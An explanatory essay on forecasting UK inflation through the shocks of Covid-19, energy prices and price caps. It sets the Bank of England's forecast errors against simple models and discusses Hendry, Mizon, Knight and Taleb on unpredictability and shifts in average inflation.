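# Forecasting inflation through unprecedented shocks: Covid-19, energy prices and government price interventions

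## How inflation is forecast and how forecasts are judged

Inflation is the rate at which consumer prices in general rise. Central banks need to forecast it because interest rates take time to affect prices, so a committee setting rates today has to judge where inflation will be in a year or two. Governments, employers and trade unions also use inflation forecasts for budgets and pay deals. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be 3.4% at the end of 2022, but it was 10.8%. Other central banks and private forecasters made errors of a similar size. How much of this error forecasters could have avoided is still disputed, and the answer depends on what a forecast is and how it should be judged.

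### Measuring inflation

Statistical agencies measure consumer prices with an index that compares the cost of a large basket of goods and services with its cost in a base year, weighting each item by its share of household spending. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes the Consumer Prices Index (CPI) every month, with 2015 set at 100. The index rose from 139.8 in October 2025 to 144.9 in October 2026. Headline inflation, the twelve-month rise in the whole index, was therefore 3.6%. Core inflation, which excludes energy and food (the ONS also excludes alcohol and tobacco), was 2.8%. Motor fuel prices, which rose 33.2% over the year, count towards headline inflation but not core.

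Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, developed a common method so that countries could compare their inflation rates. The euro area's index is the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices (HICP), and the British CPI follows the same method. The ONS prefers a wider measure that adds owner-occupiers' housing costs and council tax, but forecasts of UK inflation are mostly for the CPI, because the Bank of England's 2% target is set for that index.

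Each month, the annual inflation rate gains the latest monthly price change and loses the one from a year earlier. British prices rose by 0.7% in April 2026 alone, yet the annual rate fell from 3.3% to 2.8% because a larger rise from April 2025 dropped out of the calculation. Short-range forecasting is easier because most of the monthly changes that make up next quarter's annual rate have already happened.

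### Kinds of forecast

The simplest method is the random walk, which uses the latest value as the forecast for every future date. Coroneo (2025) notes in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that such naive forecasts are hard to beat consistently, since they carry little risk of fitting chance patterns in past data.

An autoregression (AR) predicts a variable from its own past values. With one lag the equation is

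yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where y is inflation, c a constant, φ a coefficient between −1 and 1, and ε the part that the equation leaves unpredicted. Suppose that c is 1 and φ is 0.5. If inflation is now 6%, the forecast for the next period is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4%, then 3%, then 2.5%, and the sequence closes in on c/(1 − φ) = 2%. An autoregression of this type always predicts a return to one average, which does no harm so long as inflation really does keep returning there.

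A vector autoregression (VAR) applies the same idea to several variables together, so that past wages and output help to predict inflation, and past inflation helps to predict wages and output. The Bank of England's version has 20 variables and therefore 400 coefficients for each lag, but quarterly data since 1997 provide little more than a hundred observations of each variable. Bank staff therefore estimate a Bayesian VAR, in which a prior assumption pulls the coefficients towards simple values unless the data provide good evidence for other values.

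Structural models start from economic theory. Central banks commonly use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, whose equations describe how households spend, how firms set prices and how interest rates affect both. The Bank of England has used one called COMPASS since 2011. In these models, inflation rises when the economy has little spare capacity, a relation economists call the Phillips curve, and when costs rise. Their forecasts come with an account of why prices are moving, which a central bank needs to explain its decisions.

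Surveys pool the forecasts of people who may be using any of these methods. The UK Treasury collects forecasts from about 30 professional forecasters, and the Bank runs its own survey. Nearly all forecasts involve staff judgement, because forecasters know things that their models do not contain, such as a newly announced tax change. Ben Bernanke, the former US Federal Reserve chair who reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024, accepted the need for judgement but warned that ad hoc adjustments can hide faults in the models. Coroneo shares this concern and wants forecasters to record each adjustment and the reason for it.

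### The Bank of England's procedure

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how the Bank combines all these methods in sequence. Four times a year, staff produce a forecast that reaches about three years ahead. They use statistical models for the first two quarters, the one that has just ended and the current one, because official data for both are still incomplete. For inflation, these models forecast the detailed components of the CPI, and staff extend the statistical forecast by one more quarter because price data arrive sooner than output data. After that, COMPASS provides the organising framework, and smaller models cover variables it lacks, such as unemployment. The nine-member Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the Bank's interest rate (Bank Rate), can then ask for adjustments.

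The Bank's forecast takes some future paths as given, rather than producing them with its models. These paths are called conditioning assumptions. The Bank takes the path of its own interest rate from financial markets, oil and gas prices from futures contracts, and tax and spending from announced government policy. When committee members doubt one of these paths, the published forecast may not be the outcome they think most likely. Such doubt is often reasonable. Coroneo found that market expectations were poor predictors of the interest rates the Bank went on to set. In 2010–11 markets expected a tightening that never came, and in the recent inflation they kept expecting looser policy than the Bank delivered. Committee members used to call the published numbers their best collective judgement, but now describe them as a "reasonable baseline".

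### Error, bias, accuracy and intervals

A forecast's origin is the date it is made, and its horizon is the time from then to the date it refers to. The forecast error is the outturn minus the forecast, so a positive error means inflation was higher than forecast. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper by Bank staff, gives the Bank's successive forecasts next to the outturns. Four of these forecasts, each with a horizon of four quarters, make a convenient example.

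| Forecast origin | Quarter forecast | Forecast (%) | Outturn (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 2022 Q4 | 3.40 | 10.78 | +7.38 |
| February 2022 | 2023 Q1 | 5.21 | 10.26 | +5.05 |
| May 2022 | 2023 Q2 | 6.65 | 8.34 | +1.69 |
| August 2022 | 2023 Q3 | 9.52 | 6.70 | −2.82 |

Bias is the average error with its sign. Here it is +2.8 percentage points, meaning the Bank's forecasts were too low on average over these four quarters. Positive and negative errors cancel in this average, so measures of accuracy remove the signs. The mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors, is 4.2 points. The root mean squared error (RMSE), the measure forecasters use most often, is the square root of the average squared error. It is 4.8 points, larger than the mean absolute error because squaring gives extra weight to the worst misses. Bank staff also test for efficiency,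 meaning whether information available when the forecast was made would have improved it. Their inflation forecasts pass most of these tests, but their unemployment forecasts fail nearly all of them.

A forecast interval is a range that should contain the outturn with a stated probability, usually 95%. It is normally calculated as the forecast plus or minus twice its typical error. The typical error (RMSE) of the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts was 0.6 points in 2015–19, so the forecast of 3.4% from November 2021 would have had an interval of roughly 2.2% to 4.6%. (The Bank published fuller information about risk in "fan charts", which relied heavily on judgement.) The outturn was more than twelve times the typical error away from the forecast. Such intervals are reliable only if future errors resemble past ones. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*,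 the econometricians Jennifer Castle and David Hendry fit an autoregression to monthly UK output for 2017–19 and project it through 2020. The interval looks sensible until they add the outturns, which show a drop in output far larger than the width of the interval.

### The shocks since 2020

Four events recur in the evidence.

- 2020: governments closed large parts of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19. UK output had its largest fall on record, while a state scheme that paid the wages of idle workers held unemployment down.
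- 2021: demand returned faster than supply chains recovered, and goods prices rose. Wholesale gas climbed by more than 600% in the year to January 2022. UK inflation reached 4.9% in the last quarter of 2021, against a peak of 4.0% in the Bank's August forecast.
- February 2022: Russia invaded Ukraine, and energy and food prices rose again around the world. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% that October. The European Central Bank had projected 3.2% for the euro area in 2022, and the rate that December was 9.2%.
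- Late February 2026: war broke out between the United States and Iran. Vijay Vaitheeswaran, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations*, called the result the largest oil supply disruption in market history. By late October Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged $108 a barrel, about 70% more than before the war, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November. UK inflation was 3.5% in September, already 0.4 points above the Bank's July forecast, and the Bank expected about 5% by mid-2027. Later in November the International Energy Agency warned of a historic threat to energy security, as reported in Euronews' *Iran conflict sparks historic energy security threat, IEA warns* (2026).

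### Errors grew for every method at once

Bank staff split their record into the years before Covid and the years after it. For CPI inflation, in percentage points:

| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| RMSE, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Bias, 2015–19 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bias, 2022–25 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
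| Bias of an autoregression, 2022–25 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Before the pandemic the Bank's inflation forecasts had almost no bias. Afterwards its two-year forecasts were too low by nearly four percentage points on average. The autoregression in the last row uses no economic theory, committee judgement or assumption about gas prices, yet its bias at two and three years was almost the same as the Bank's.

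Staff then compared the Bank's forecasts with those from other methods over the whole of 2015–25. They re-estimated each model quarter by quarter on the data available at the time and divided its RMSE by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. The random walk figures come from Abiry and colleagues, who ran the same exercise.

| RMSE relative to the Bank's | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
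|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian VAR | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS without judgement | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Bank's forecasts for the current quarter are much more accurate than those of the models in that column, mostly because its staff have monthly prices and surveys that the models lack. When Abiry and colleagues fed the staff's near-term estimates into the Bayesian VAR and COMPASS, the current-quarter gap disappeared. The Bank's lead shrinks quickly as the horizon lengthens, and at two years its forecasts were about as accurate as those from an equation based on past inflation.

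COMPASS appears to forecast slightly better than the Bank at longer horizons, but this may partly reflect hindsight. The comparison uses the version that the Bank adopted in February 2025, after staff had improved its treatment of energy following the 2022 shock. Staff estimated it on the data available at each date, but that version did not exist in 2021. The ratios are also a poor guide to accuracy in calm years. Because the RMSE squares errors, a typical one-year error from 2022–25 weighs about forty times as much as one from 2015–19, so the full-decade comparison largely reflects a single episode.

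Coroneo, who works at the University of York and not at the Bank, reached similar results with a different design. She split the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014–23 in half at the end of 2018 and compared them with a random walk and an autoregression. At one year ahead, the mean error of the Bank's forecasts went from −0.54 points in the first half to +1.36 in the second. The random walk's mean error went from 0.00 to +1.37 and the autoregression's from −0.42 to +1.49. The Bank's own table shows almost no bias before Covid, but Coroneo's window starts a year earlier, and such averages depend heavily on where the sample begins. The median error of the Bank's one-year forecasts in the second half was −0.20, so more than half of them were too high, and a few very large underestimates produced the positive mean.

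She used the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether the differences between methods could be due to chance. The researcher chooses a loss function, which sets how heavily each error counts, then subtracts one forecast's loss from the other's in every quarter and tests whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. The Bank's forecasts had the lower loss in almost every comparison. In the first half, this advantage was statistically significant under all her loss functions only for the current quarter and two years ahead. In the second half, significance depended on the loss function. With absolute errors, the Bank beat the random walk at every horizon and the autoregression up to a year ahead. The evidence was weaker under other loss functions, including squared error, which the RMSE uses. She found no significant difference between the Bank's forecasts and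 the Treasury's survey of forecasters, except at the one-year horizon, where the Bank did better under a loss function that penalizes forecasts for being too high.

### What a comparison between forecasters can settle

Comparing forecasting methods over the same period shows whether inflation became harder to forecast or one forecaster got worse. The Bank of England's errors grew during the pandemic and the gas price shock, but so did those of rival methods. Bank staff conclude that much of the deterioration reflects a more volatile economy rather than specific defects in their approach. There is good evidence that no readily available alternative would have done clearly better over the decade.

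A ratio of 1.0 is much weaker evidence that the errors were unavoidable, because it would also appear if all the forecasters had made the same mistake, and the rivals were not independent of one another. The autoregression and the Bayesian VAR were estimated on data that begin in 1997, a period with no inflation like that of 2022. Beyond the current quarter, the Bayesian VAR and COMPASS used the same paths for energy and interest rates as the Bank, so a wrong path for gas affected all three forecasts. Coroneo suggests that the Bank and the surveyed forecasters resemble each other partly because both rely on market expectations for interest rates, and she cites an older finding that forecasters with different theories and methods tend to make similar mistakes.

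The samples are also small. Coroneo had 20 quarters in each half, and her survey comparison has one observation a year. The Diebold–Mariano test also assumes that the gap between two forecasts' losses has a stable average and variance. A burst of inflation violates that assumption, so a large difference in performance may not be statistically significant. Lloyd, Moreira and Zacek (2026) report in *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* that outside economists at a forum in Leeds in April 2026 suggested that the Bank add more tests designed for small samples. A good score also doesn't show that the model is sound. Castle and Hendry point out that a model that omits an important influence can forecast well for years, until that influence changes.

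Bank staff attribute about half of the peak error to energy prices, but that estimate comes from rerunning a model with the actual prices, separately from the comparison. The result of a comparison also depends on which forecasts it includes. Castle and colleagues used successive forecast errors to detect shifts in the trend of inflation as they happened and adjusted later forecasts accordingly. They found that, for the years after the pandemic, such forecasts could have been more accurate than the Bank's. Abiry and colleagues cite this work as a possible extension of the Bank's own methods.

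## Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Forecasters can allow for some kinds of surprise but not others, so the dispute over how much of the error after 2020 was avoidable is partly about which kind of surprise they faced. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, the econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon define intrinsic, instance and extrinsic unpredictability.

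### Three kinds of unpredictability

Intrinsic unpredictability is chance variation in a known distribution. (A distribution is the set of values a variable can take, with the probability of each.) A variable ε is intrinsically unpredictable if

D(εₜ | Iₜ₋₁) = D(εₜ)

where D is the distribution and Iₜ₋₁ stands for everything known one period earlier. The equality means that this knowledge leaves the odds as they were. A fair die satisfies it, since a player who has recorded every earlier roll still faces a one-in-six chance of each face. Forecasters hope that the error term of an autoregression satisfies it too, because then the equation has used all the information in past inflation and only chance is left. Nobody can forecast such an error, but a forecaster can work out how large it is likely to be, so the usual forecast intervals are reliable.

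Instance unpredictability is the possibility of a rare, extreme draw from a known distribution with fat tails, meaning that values very far from the average are uncommon but do occur. In the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean (the standard deviation measures the typical distance from it), and a value eight standard deviations away practically never appears. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, refers to fat-tailed draws six to eight standard deviations from the mean. Each period carries the same small probability of such a draw, so a forecaster can know how likely one is without knowing when it will come or how large it will be.

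Hendry and Mizon cite the economist Robert Barro, who found 84 "consumption disasters" (falls of more than 10% in consumption per head) in 21 countries over about 150 years. Most happened in wartime, and the rate was roughly one per country every four decades. A finance ministry could plan with that figure without knowing when the next disaster would come. But the figure is useful only if the rate stays the same, and the disasters became much rarer after the Second World War.

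Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution itself shifts without warning. The formal condition is

Dₜ₊₁(·) ≠ Dₜ(·) for some t

and the shift must itself be unpredictable, since people would allow for a change that they saw coming. Hendry and Mizon think that location shifts, lasting changes in the average, usually do the most damage. Their examples include the average age at death, which has risen from around 40 to around 80 since 1400. Someone who dies at 80 today is an ordinary case from a distribution with a different mean, and not an extreme draw from the medieval one. New laws, technologies, financial products and political regimes can all cause such shifts.

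Hendry and Mizon describe intrinsic and instance unpredictability as close to "known unknowns", because a forecaster can calculate the probabilities correctly beforehand, as with dice. Only extrinsic unpredictability resembles "unknown unknowns". But they concede that in practice instance unpredictability is usually an unknown unknown as well, because nobody knows the true distribution of an economic variable, and the tail has the fewest observations from which to estimate it.

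### Why today's best forecast is biased tomorrow

Economists usually take the best forecast to be the conditional expectation, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities given what is known today. Textbooks prove that its errors average zero and that no other forecast has a smaller mean squared error. Hendry and Mizon show that the proof needs the distribution to stay the same. Suppose that ε varies around a mean of μₜ today and μₜ₊₁ tomorrow. The forecaster has only today's distribution to average over, so

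forecast = ∫ ε Dₜ(ε) dε = μₜ

but the outturn comes from tomorrow's distribution, and the forecast error therefore averages μₜ₊₁ − μₜ. If inflation has averaged 2% and the average moves to 5%, the forecast will be three points too low on average, even though the forecaster knew the old distribution perfectly and made no mistake in using it. An unbiased forecast would have required tomorrow's distribution, which Hendry and Mizon call a crystal-ball predictor.

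They apply the same reasoning to missing information. While a distribution stays constant, a forecaster who ignores something relevant, such as wages, makes larger errors, but the errors still average zero. Ignoring information about a coming shift does much more harm, because it biases the forecast. This may help explain why the Bank of England's two-year forecasts after the pandemic were as biased as those of a simple autoregression, although its staff had far more information than the autoregression used. A long series of temporary shocks in the same direction could have produced a similar bias, so the bias alone doesn't prove that the inflation process had shifted.

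### Single surprises and runs of surprises

Outturns provide some evidence about which kind of surprise has occurred. After an extreme draw from an unchanged distribution, the next independent draw will probably be ordinary. Hendry and Mizon put a limit on the odds with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

Pr(|y − μ| ≥ sσ) ≤ 1/s²

Here μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and s any positive number. The chance of a draw at least 10 standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100, so the chance of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. Borrowing Nassim Taleb's term for rare, high-impact surprises, they conclude that "flocks of 'Black Swans' are improbable". After a shift in the mean, however, every new value falls near the new mean and looks extreme relative to the old one. Hendry thinks this explains why investment managers in the 2008 financial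 crisis complained of repeated events many standard deviations from past behaviour.

*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares US inflation in each month of 2021, expressed as an annual rate, with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts for the whole year. Inflation was below the consensus in August and above it in the other 11 months, by almost seven percentage points in June. If each month were equally likely to be above or below the consensus, independently of the others, at least 11 of the 12 would be above it about three times in a thousand. This calculation is rough because it compares monthly inflation with a forecast for the year, and because the months aren't independent, since a shortage can push prices up for several months. The run of high inflation is good evidence against a one-off random shock, but weaker evidence that average inflation had changed permanently.

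How a price shock appears also depends on the measure used. Hendry and Mizon point out that an extreme change in a variable shifts its level unless something reverses the change. If petrol prices jump in March and stay there, monthly inflation has a single outlier, the price index shifts permanently, and the annual rate is higher for exactly twelve months. Someone who looked only at the annual rate could mistake one event for a year-long run of surprises. Even with monthly data, one or two observations aren't enough to tell the difference, and Hendry and Mizon doubt that households and firms are any better at it than economists.

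### Knight, Taleb, and Frydman and Tabor

Frank Knight (1921) distinguished between surprises with and without calculable odds in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases too nearly unique to belong to such a group. A fire insurer faces risk because it can estimate its rate of loss from thousands of similar houses, while a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces uncertainty because no other decisions are similar enough to estimate the odds from.

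Knight attributed uncertainty to a lack of comparable cases, so the manufacturer would face it even in an economy whose processes never changed. Extrinsic unpredictability, by contrast, comes from change over time. But Knight argued that if all changes followed known laws, people could foresee them and nobody would make a profit or loss from them. Hendry and Mizon likewise see no problem in a shift that forecasters can model and predict.

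In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his 2011 testimony to the US Congress, Taleb defines Black Swans as large, consequential deviations that a given observer did not predict, and argues that nobody can measure their risk. Hendry and Mizon's version, a draw from a fat-tailed distribution of known form, is much milder. A paper Taleb attached to the testimony shows why the difference matters. For each of 43 financial and commodity series, he calculated kurtosis, a standard measure of how fat the tails are, and the share of it that came from the largest daily move. That share would be about 0.6% for 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, but it was 79% for crude oil over 26 years of data. An estimate that depends so heavily on one day cannot give reliable odds for the next extreme day. Taleb adds that tiny errors in a model's parameters can lead it to understate the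 probability of a 12-standard-deviation event by a factor of nearly a trillion.

Roman Frydman and Morten Nyboe Tabor apply Knight's idea to inflation in *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty* (2022). They fitted a one-lag autoregression to quarterly US inflation from 1969 to early 2022, predicting each quarter's inflation as a constant c plus φ times the previous quarter's. With c and φ fixed over the whole period, the implied average inflation rate, c/(1 − φ), was about 3.6%, but the equation failed all their checks that it described the data adequately. They then used a search algorithm to find dates at which c or φ changed. The implied average was about 5% at the start, nearly 12% for a quarter in late 1974, 2.5% from 1983 to 2006 and 1.7% after 2007. From 2021 the estimate of φ was slightly above 1, so the equation no longer implied an average to which inflation would return.

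Frydman and Tabor call these shifts non-recurring, and much of their argument depends on this claim. Some economic models let the economy switch between, say, a calm state and a turbulent one with fixed probabilities. A forecaster using such a model could estimate the odds of the next switch from earlier ones, which would make it a known unknown. Frydman and Tabor did not find a small set of states that kept recurring, and infer that nobody can assign probabilities to the timing or size of the next shift. Their evidence for frequent shifts is weaker than it looks. The second equation was bound to fit better than the first because it has 16 estimated values of c and φ instead of two, and some of the "shifts" last one quarter and could just as well be outliers. The fall in average inflation after the early 1980s is a far clearer shift because it lasted for decades.

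### Four cases

These notions are easier to judge against particular events. The table lists what a forecaster could have known beforehand in each case.

| Case | Event | Timing | Size | Effect on consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll of a die | Certain | Known | Six values with equal odds | None |
| Pandemic | Foreseen as a kind of event | Unknown | Unknown, with a very fat tail | No estimate |
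| Gas cut-off | A recognised possibility | Unknown | Unknown, though futures prices gave a guide | Direct effect roughly calculable, later effects not |
| New price cap | A familiar policy tool | Unknown until announced | Unknown until announced | Direct effect calculable once announced |

A die is the standard example of intrinsic unpredictability, but only while it remains the same die. If someone swaps it for a loaded one during the game, the player's odds become wrong, and no study of the earlier rolls could have predicted the swap. The player will notice only when sixes keep coming up. Knight observed that when results depart from the calculated odds, people assume that some cause is at work, and that they generally turn out to be right.

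Whether Covid-19 was an unknown unknown is disputed. Donald Trump said that nobody had ever seen anything like it. Frankel (2020), in *Foreseeable Unforeseeables*, replied that influenza had killed 675,000 Americans in 1918–19. The Conversation's *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event?* recalls years of warnings from health experts about the next outbreak. Taleb, in The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan*, called Covid-19 wholly predictable and was irritated that people applied his term to it. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied pandemics over the past 2,500 years and found that the distribution of deaths has an extremely fat tail. On this view a pandemic is a case of instance unpredictability, although they warn that uncertainty about the parameters easily invalidates point estimates.

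In *Coronavirus*, the economist John Kay (2020) published extracts from a book that he and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, finished before anyone had heard of the virus. They expected an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but thought it misleading to give catastrophic pandemics a probability. One reason was that the harm from a disease depends at least as much on medical knowledge as on the germ. Antibiotics, for example, now easily cure the plague that caused the Black Death. Outbreaks centuries apart may therefore not come from one distribution, which weakens the case for pooling data on deaths from 2,500 years of outbreaks.

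This disagreement matters less to inflation forecasters than it seems, because even a forecaster who knew the exact distribution of pandemic deaths could not have derived a distribution for consumer prices from it. The effect on prices depended on lockdowns, state payments to idle workers, and how fast demand and supply recovered. The pandemic was foreseeable, but its effect on prices was close to an unknown unknown because forecasters had no record of governments closing modern economies on that scale.

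A gas cut-off is harder to predict, but its consequences are easier to estimate. Energy has a published weight in the price index, so a forecaster who knew the future price of gas could work out much of the direct effect on inflation, though not how far wages and other prices would follow. But energy prices are hard to forecast. Hendry and Mizon note that oil price changes are often significant in models of inflation but are at least as hard to forecast as inflation itself. Adding energy prices to a model can therefore explain a forecast error afterwards without having helped to prevent it. Wholesale gas prices had already soared before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but nobody could know whether they would fall back, as futures markets might suggest, or rise further.

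A price cap becomes much more predictable once a government announces it. Until then, it resembles the policy changes that account for most of the sudden shifts in Hendry's chart of post-war British growth. Those changes were almost always unexpected. After the announcement, forecasters know the cap's start date, its level and usually its planned end. The cap may still change the normal relation between wholesale and retail prices, but forecasters know when to expect that structural change. The remaining unknown is political, since ministers may extend the cap or drop it early. The Bank of England's forecast includes only announced policy, so even a cap that its staff privately thought likely would have been left out until ministers confirmed it.

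### Was the miss unavoidable?

The case that forecasters could not have avoided their errors has four steps.

1. Nothing like the shocks of 2020–22 had happened in the years that forecasters' data covered.
2. Without comparable cases, nobody could calculate a probability for such shocks.
3. Without a probability, nobody could forecast them.
4. Nobody is at fault for failing to make an impossible forecast.

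Whether the shocks had a precedent depends on how similar an earlier case must be. Knight admitted that nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always group cases together if they accept a loose enough similarity. The inflation of the 1970s was one candidate, and Stevanović closed most of the US forecasting gap for 2021 by drawing on it. But hindsight makes the right comparison look obvious. Stevanović replies that supply-chain pressure, rising commodity prices and loose monetary policy were all visible by December 2020. That is a fair answer for the United States in 2021, but a weaker one for European forecasters who had to anticipate a war.

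People who conclude that an event without precedent has no probability assume that probabilities come only from counting similar cases. Knight thought business people don't behave this way, since they constantly estimate the chance that their own judgements are right, but he called it "fatally misleading" to treat such an estimate as an objective probability. Kay goes further and would discuss catastrophes only through stories. Knight did see a way to give such estimates a better basis, which was to group a person's past judgements instead of past situations and count how often they were wrong. Forecasters do much the same when they build an interval from past errors, but in November 2021 the Bank's past errors came from calm years and were no more representative than past situations.

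Large shifts are also common, even if each one is unexpected. Hendry refers to a list of 55 major historical events affecting Britain and the world, many of them unanticipated and some thought impossible. A forecaster could therefore have been fairly confident that some large shift would occur within a decade or two, without knowing which. Hendry and Mizon doubt that anyone can write down a once-and-for-all distribution of such breaks, because there are too many future unknown unknowns, but they still want measures of uncertainty to reflect the likelihood of outliers and shifts. This seems right to me in practice, because forecasters who can't calculate the probability of a shift shouldn't publish intervals calculated as if it were zero.

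A forecast without a probability is possible in a limited sense. Frydman and Tabor assume that the unknown parameters of their model, though free to shift, always stay between fixed bounds. The model then gives a range for next quarter's inflation with no probabilities inside it:

[ω_L + κφ_L·y/(1 − βφ_L), ω_U + κφ_U·y/(1 − βφ_U)]

Here ω_L and ω_U are the lowest and highest levels around which inflation might settle, and β is the weight on expected inflation. The gap between output and its trend is y, φ_L and φ_U are the bounds on how persistent that gap is, and κ is the gap's effect on inflation. When output is on trend, y is zero and the range runs from ω_L to ω_U. The range's usefulness depends on the bounds. If they came from Frydman and Tabor's own estimates since 1969, the range would stretch from below 2% to almost 12%, which would have included actual inflation in 2022 but been too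 wide to give a committee much help in setting interest rates.

Narrower forecasts need information about the shift. Hendry and Mizon argue that when a relation breaks, something outside it must have changed, so it must be logically possible to foresee some shifts. They list leading indicators, surveys, internet searches and prediction markets as possible sources, but warn that any of them may fail to help in a given case and that useful signals may arrive at almost the same time as the shift. Taleb would rather have no numerical forecast. He cites experiments in which professionals were influenced by figures they knew were irrelevant, and concludes that an unreliable forecast encourages people to take more risk. But a central bank has to set an interest rate whether or not it publishes a forecast, and any rate it chooses implies some view of future inflation. Knight made a similar point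 about single decisions, where he saw no practical difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty.

Even if nobody could have forecast the onset of the shocks, that excuses only the errors made at the onset. Knight allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. But once a shift has happened, it is in the data, and Hendry and Mizon show that forecasters can then adjust for it even if they don't know its cause. Errors made several quarters later therefore need a separate defence. *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*, Tabor's summary of newer work with Frydman, offers one, that the bias of forecasts itself shifts in ways nobody can foresee. For example, the Bank's one-year forecast from August 2022 turned out too high, so adding a few points to it to correct for recent underestimates would have made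 the error worse.

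## Why a shift in average inflation defeats a forecasting model

Forecasters can adjust for a shock once it is in the data, yet their forecasts often keep missing in the same direction for a year or more. Hendry and another econometrician, Michael Clements, spent a decade developing a theory of these runs of errors, summarised in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008). They assume that the economy shifts at unexpected times, that the data are inaccurate, and that every model is wrong in ways its builders don't know. They set out to explain forecast failure, which occurs when forecasts are significantly less accurate than the model's fit to past data, or its earlier record, would suggest. Large errors alone don't count as failure, since a volatile variable is hard to forecast even with a good model.

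### Which mistakes cause repeated errors

A model of a variable that keeps returning to some average has two kinds of parameter, the average and the dynamics, which are the coefficients that determine how fast the variable returns after a disturbance. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, Hendry (2000) splits the forecast error of a vector autoregression into eight parts. Six of them come from three mistakes, each of which can affect either the average or the dynamics.

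| Mistake | Effect through the average | Effect through the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| The economy changes after the forecast | Errors in one direction | Zero on average |
| The model has the wrong form | Errors in one direction, unless the model is sound and has a freely estimated constant | Zero on average |
| The sample gives imprecise estimates | Errors in one direction if the estimate is far out by chance | Zero on average |

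The other two parts are errors in the latest data and disturbances that arrive after the forecast. An error in the latest figure has the same effect as a temporary shift in the average, until the statistical agency revises the figure. Such errors matter little for British inflation, because the ONS does not revise the CPI after first publishing it. Later disturbances make forecasts less precise, but they average zero. Hendry concludes that a change in the average is the main cause of systematic failure.

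As the previous section explained, missing information makes forecasts less accurate without biasing them. Clements and Hendry argue that other faults, such as imprecise coefficients, also rarely cause forecast failure, because they usually worsen the model's fit to past data about as much as they worsen its forecasts. In a simulated economy of two variables, they changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by between 30 and 100 times the standard deviation of the disturbances but kept the averages the same, and the series looked almost identical to the original. When they moved only the averages, by three standard deviations, the break was obvious.

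Hendry tested how easily a change in dynamics can be detected. He simulated 1,000 samples of 120 observations and changed the sign of almost every coefficient halfway through each one. Standard tests for a change in parameters detected the break in fewer than a quarter of the samples, even though its date was known. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model has the right dynamics, and the dynamics can be badly wrong for years before anyone notices.

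### The size of the error

The autoregression from the first section shows why the average matters so much. It is easier to see if the equation contains the average m directly:

yₜ = m + r(yₜ₋₁ − m) + eₜ

Here r, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of any gap from the average that remains one quarter later, and e is the disturbance. The forecast for next quarter is m + r(y_T − m), where y_T is the latest value. Repeating the step gives the forecast for h quarters ahead:

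forecast = m + rʰ(y_T − m)

Now suppose that the average moves to m* just after the forecast origin and the forecaster doesn't know. Inflation starts from the same y_T but closes in on m*, so its expected value h quarters later is m* + rʰ(y_T − m*). Subtracting the forecast gives

expected error = (1 − rʰ)(m* − m)

The starting value y_T cancels out, so the expected error depends only on the size of the shift, the horizon and r. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, derive a general version that allows for estimated parameters and for shifts that occurred some time before the forecast.

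With m = 2%, m* = 6%, r = 0.8 and h = 4, rʰ is about 0.41, and the expected error is 0.59 × 4, or about 2.4 percentage points. At one quarter ahead the error is only 0.8 points, because inflation has had little time to move away from the forecast. It grows to 3.3 points at two years and 3.7 at three, and approaches four points as the horizon lengthens. The bias of the Bank of England's autoregression for 2022–25 grew with the horizon in much the same way.

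A change in persistence, r, can shift average inflation. In the ordinary form of the equation, with a constant c, the average is c/(1 − r). With c = 0.4 and r = 0.8, this gives 2%. If c stays at 0.4 and r rises to 0.933, the average triples to 6%. Castle and colleagues call this an induced shift. A fairly small increase in persistence can therefore cause forecast failure unless the constant changes to offset it.

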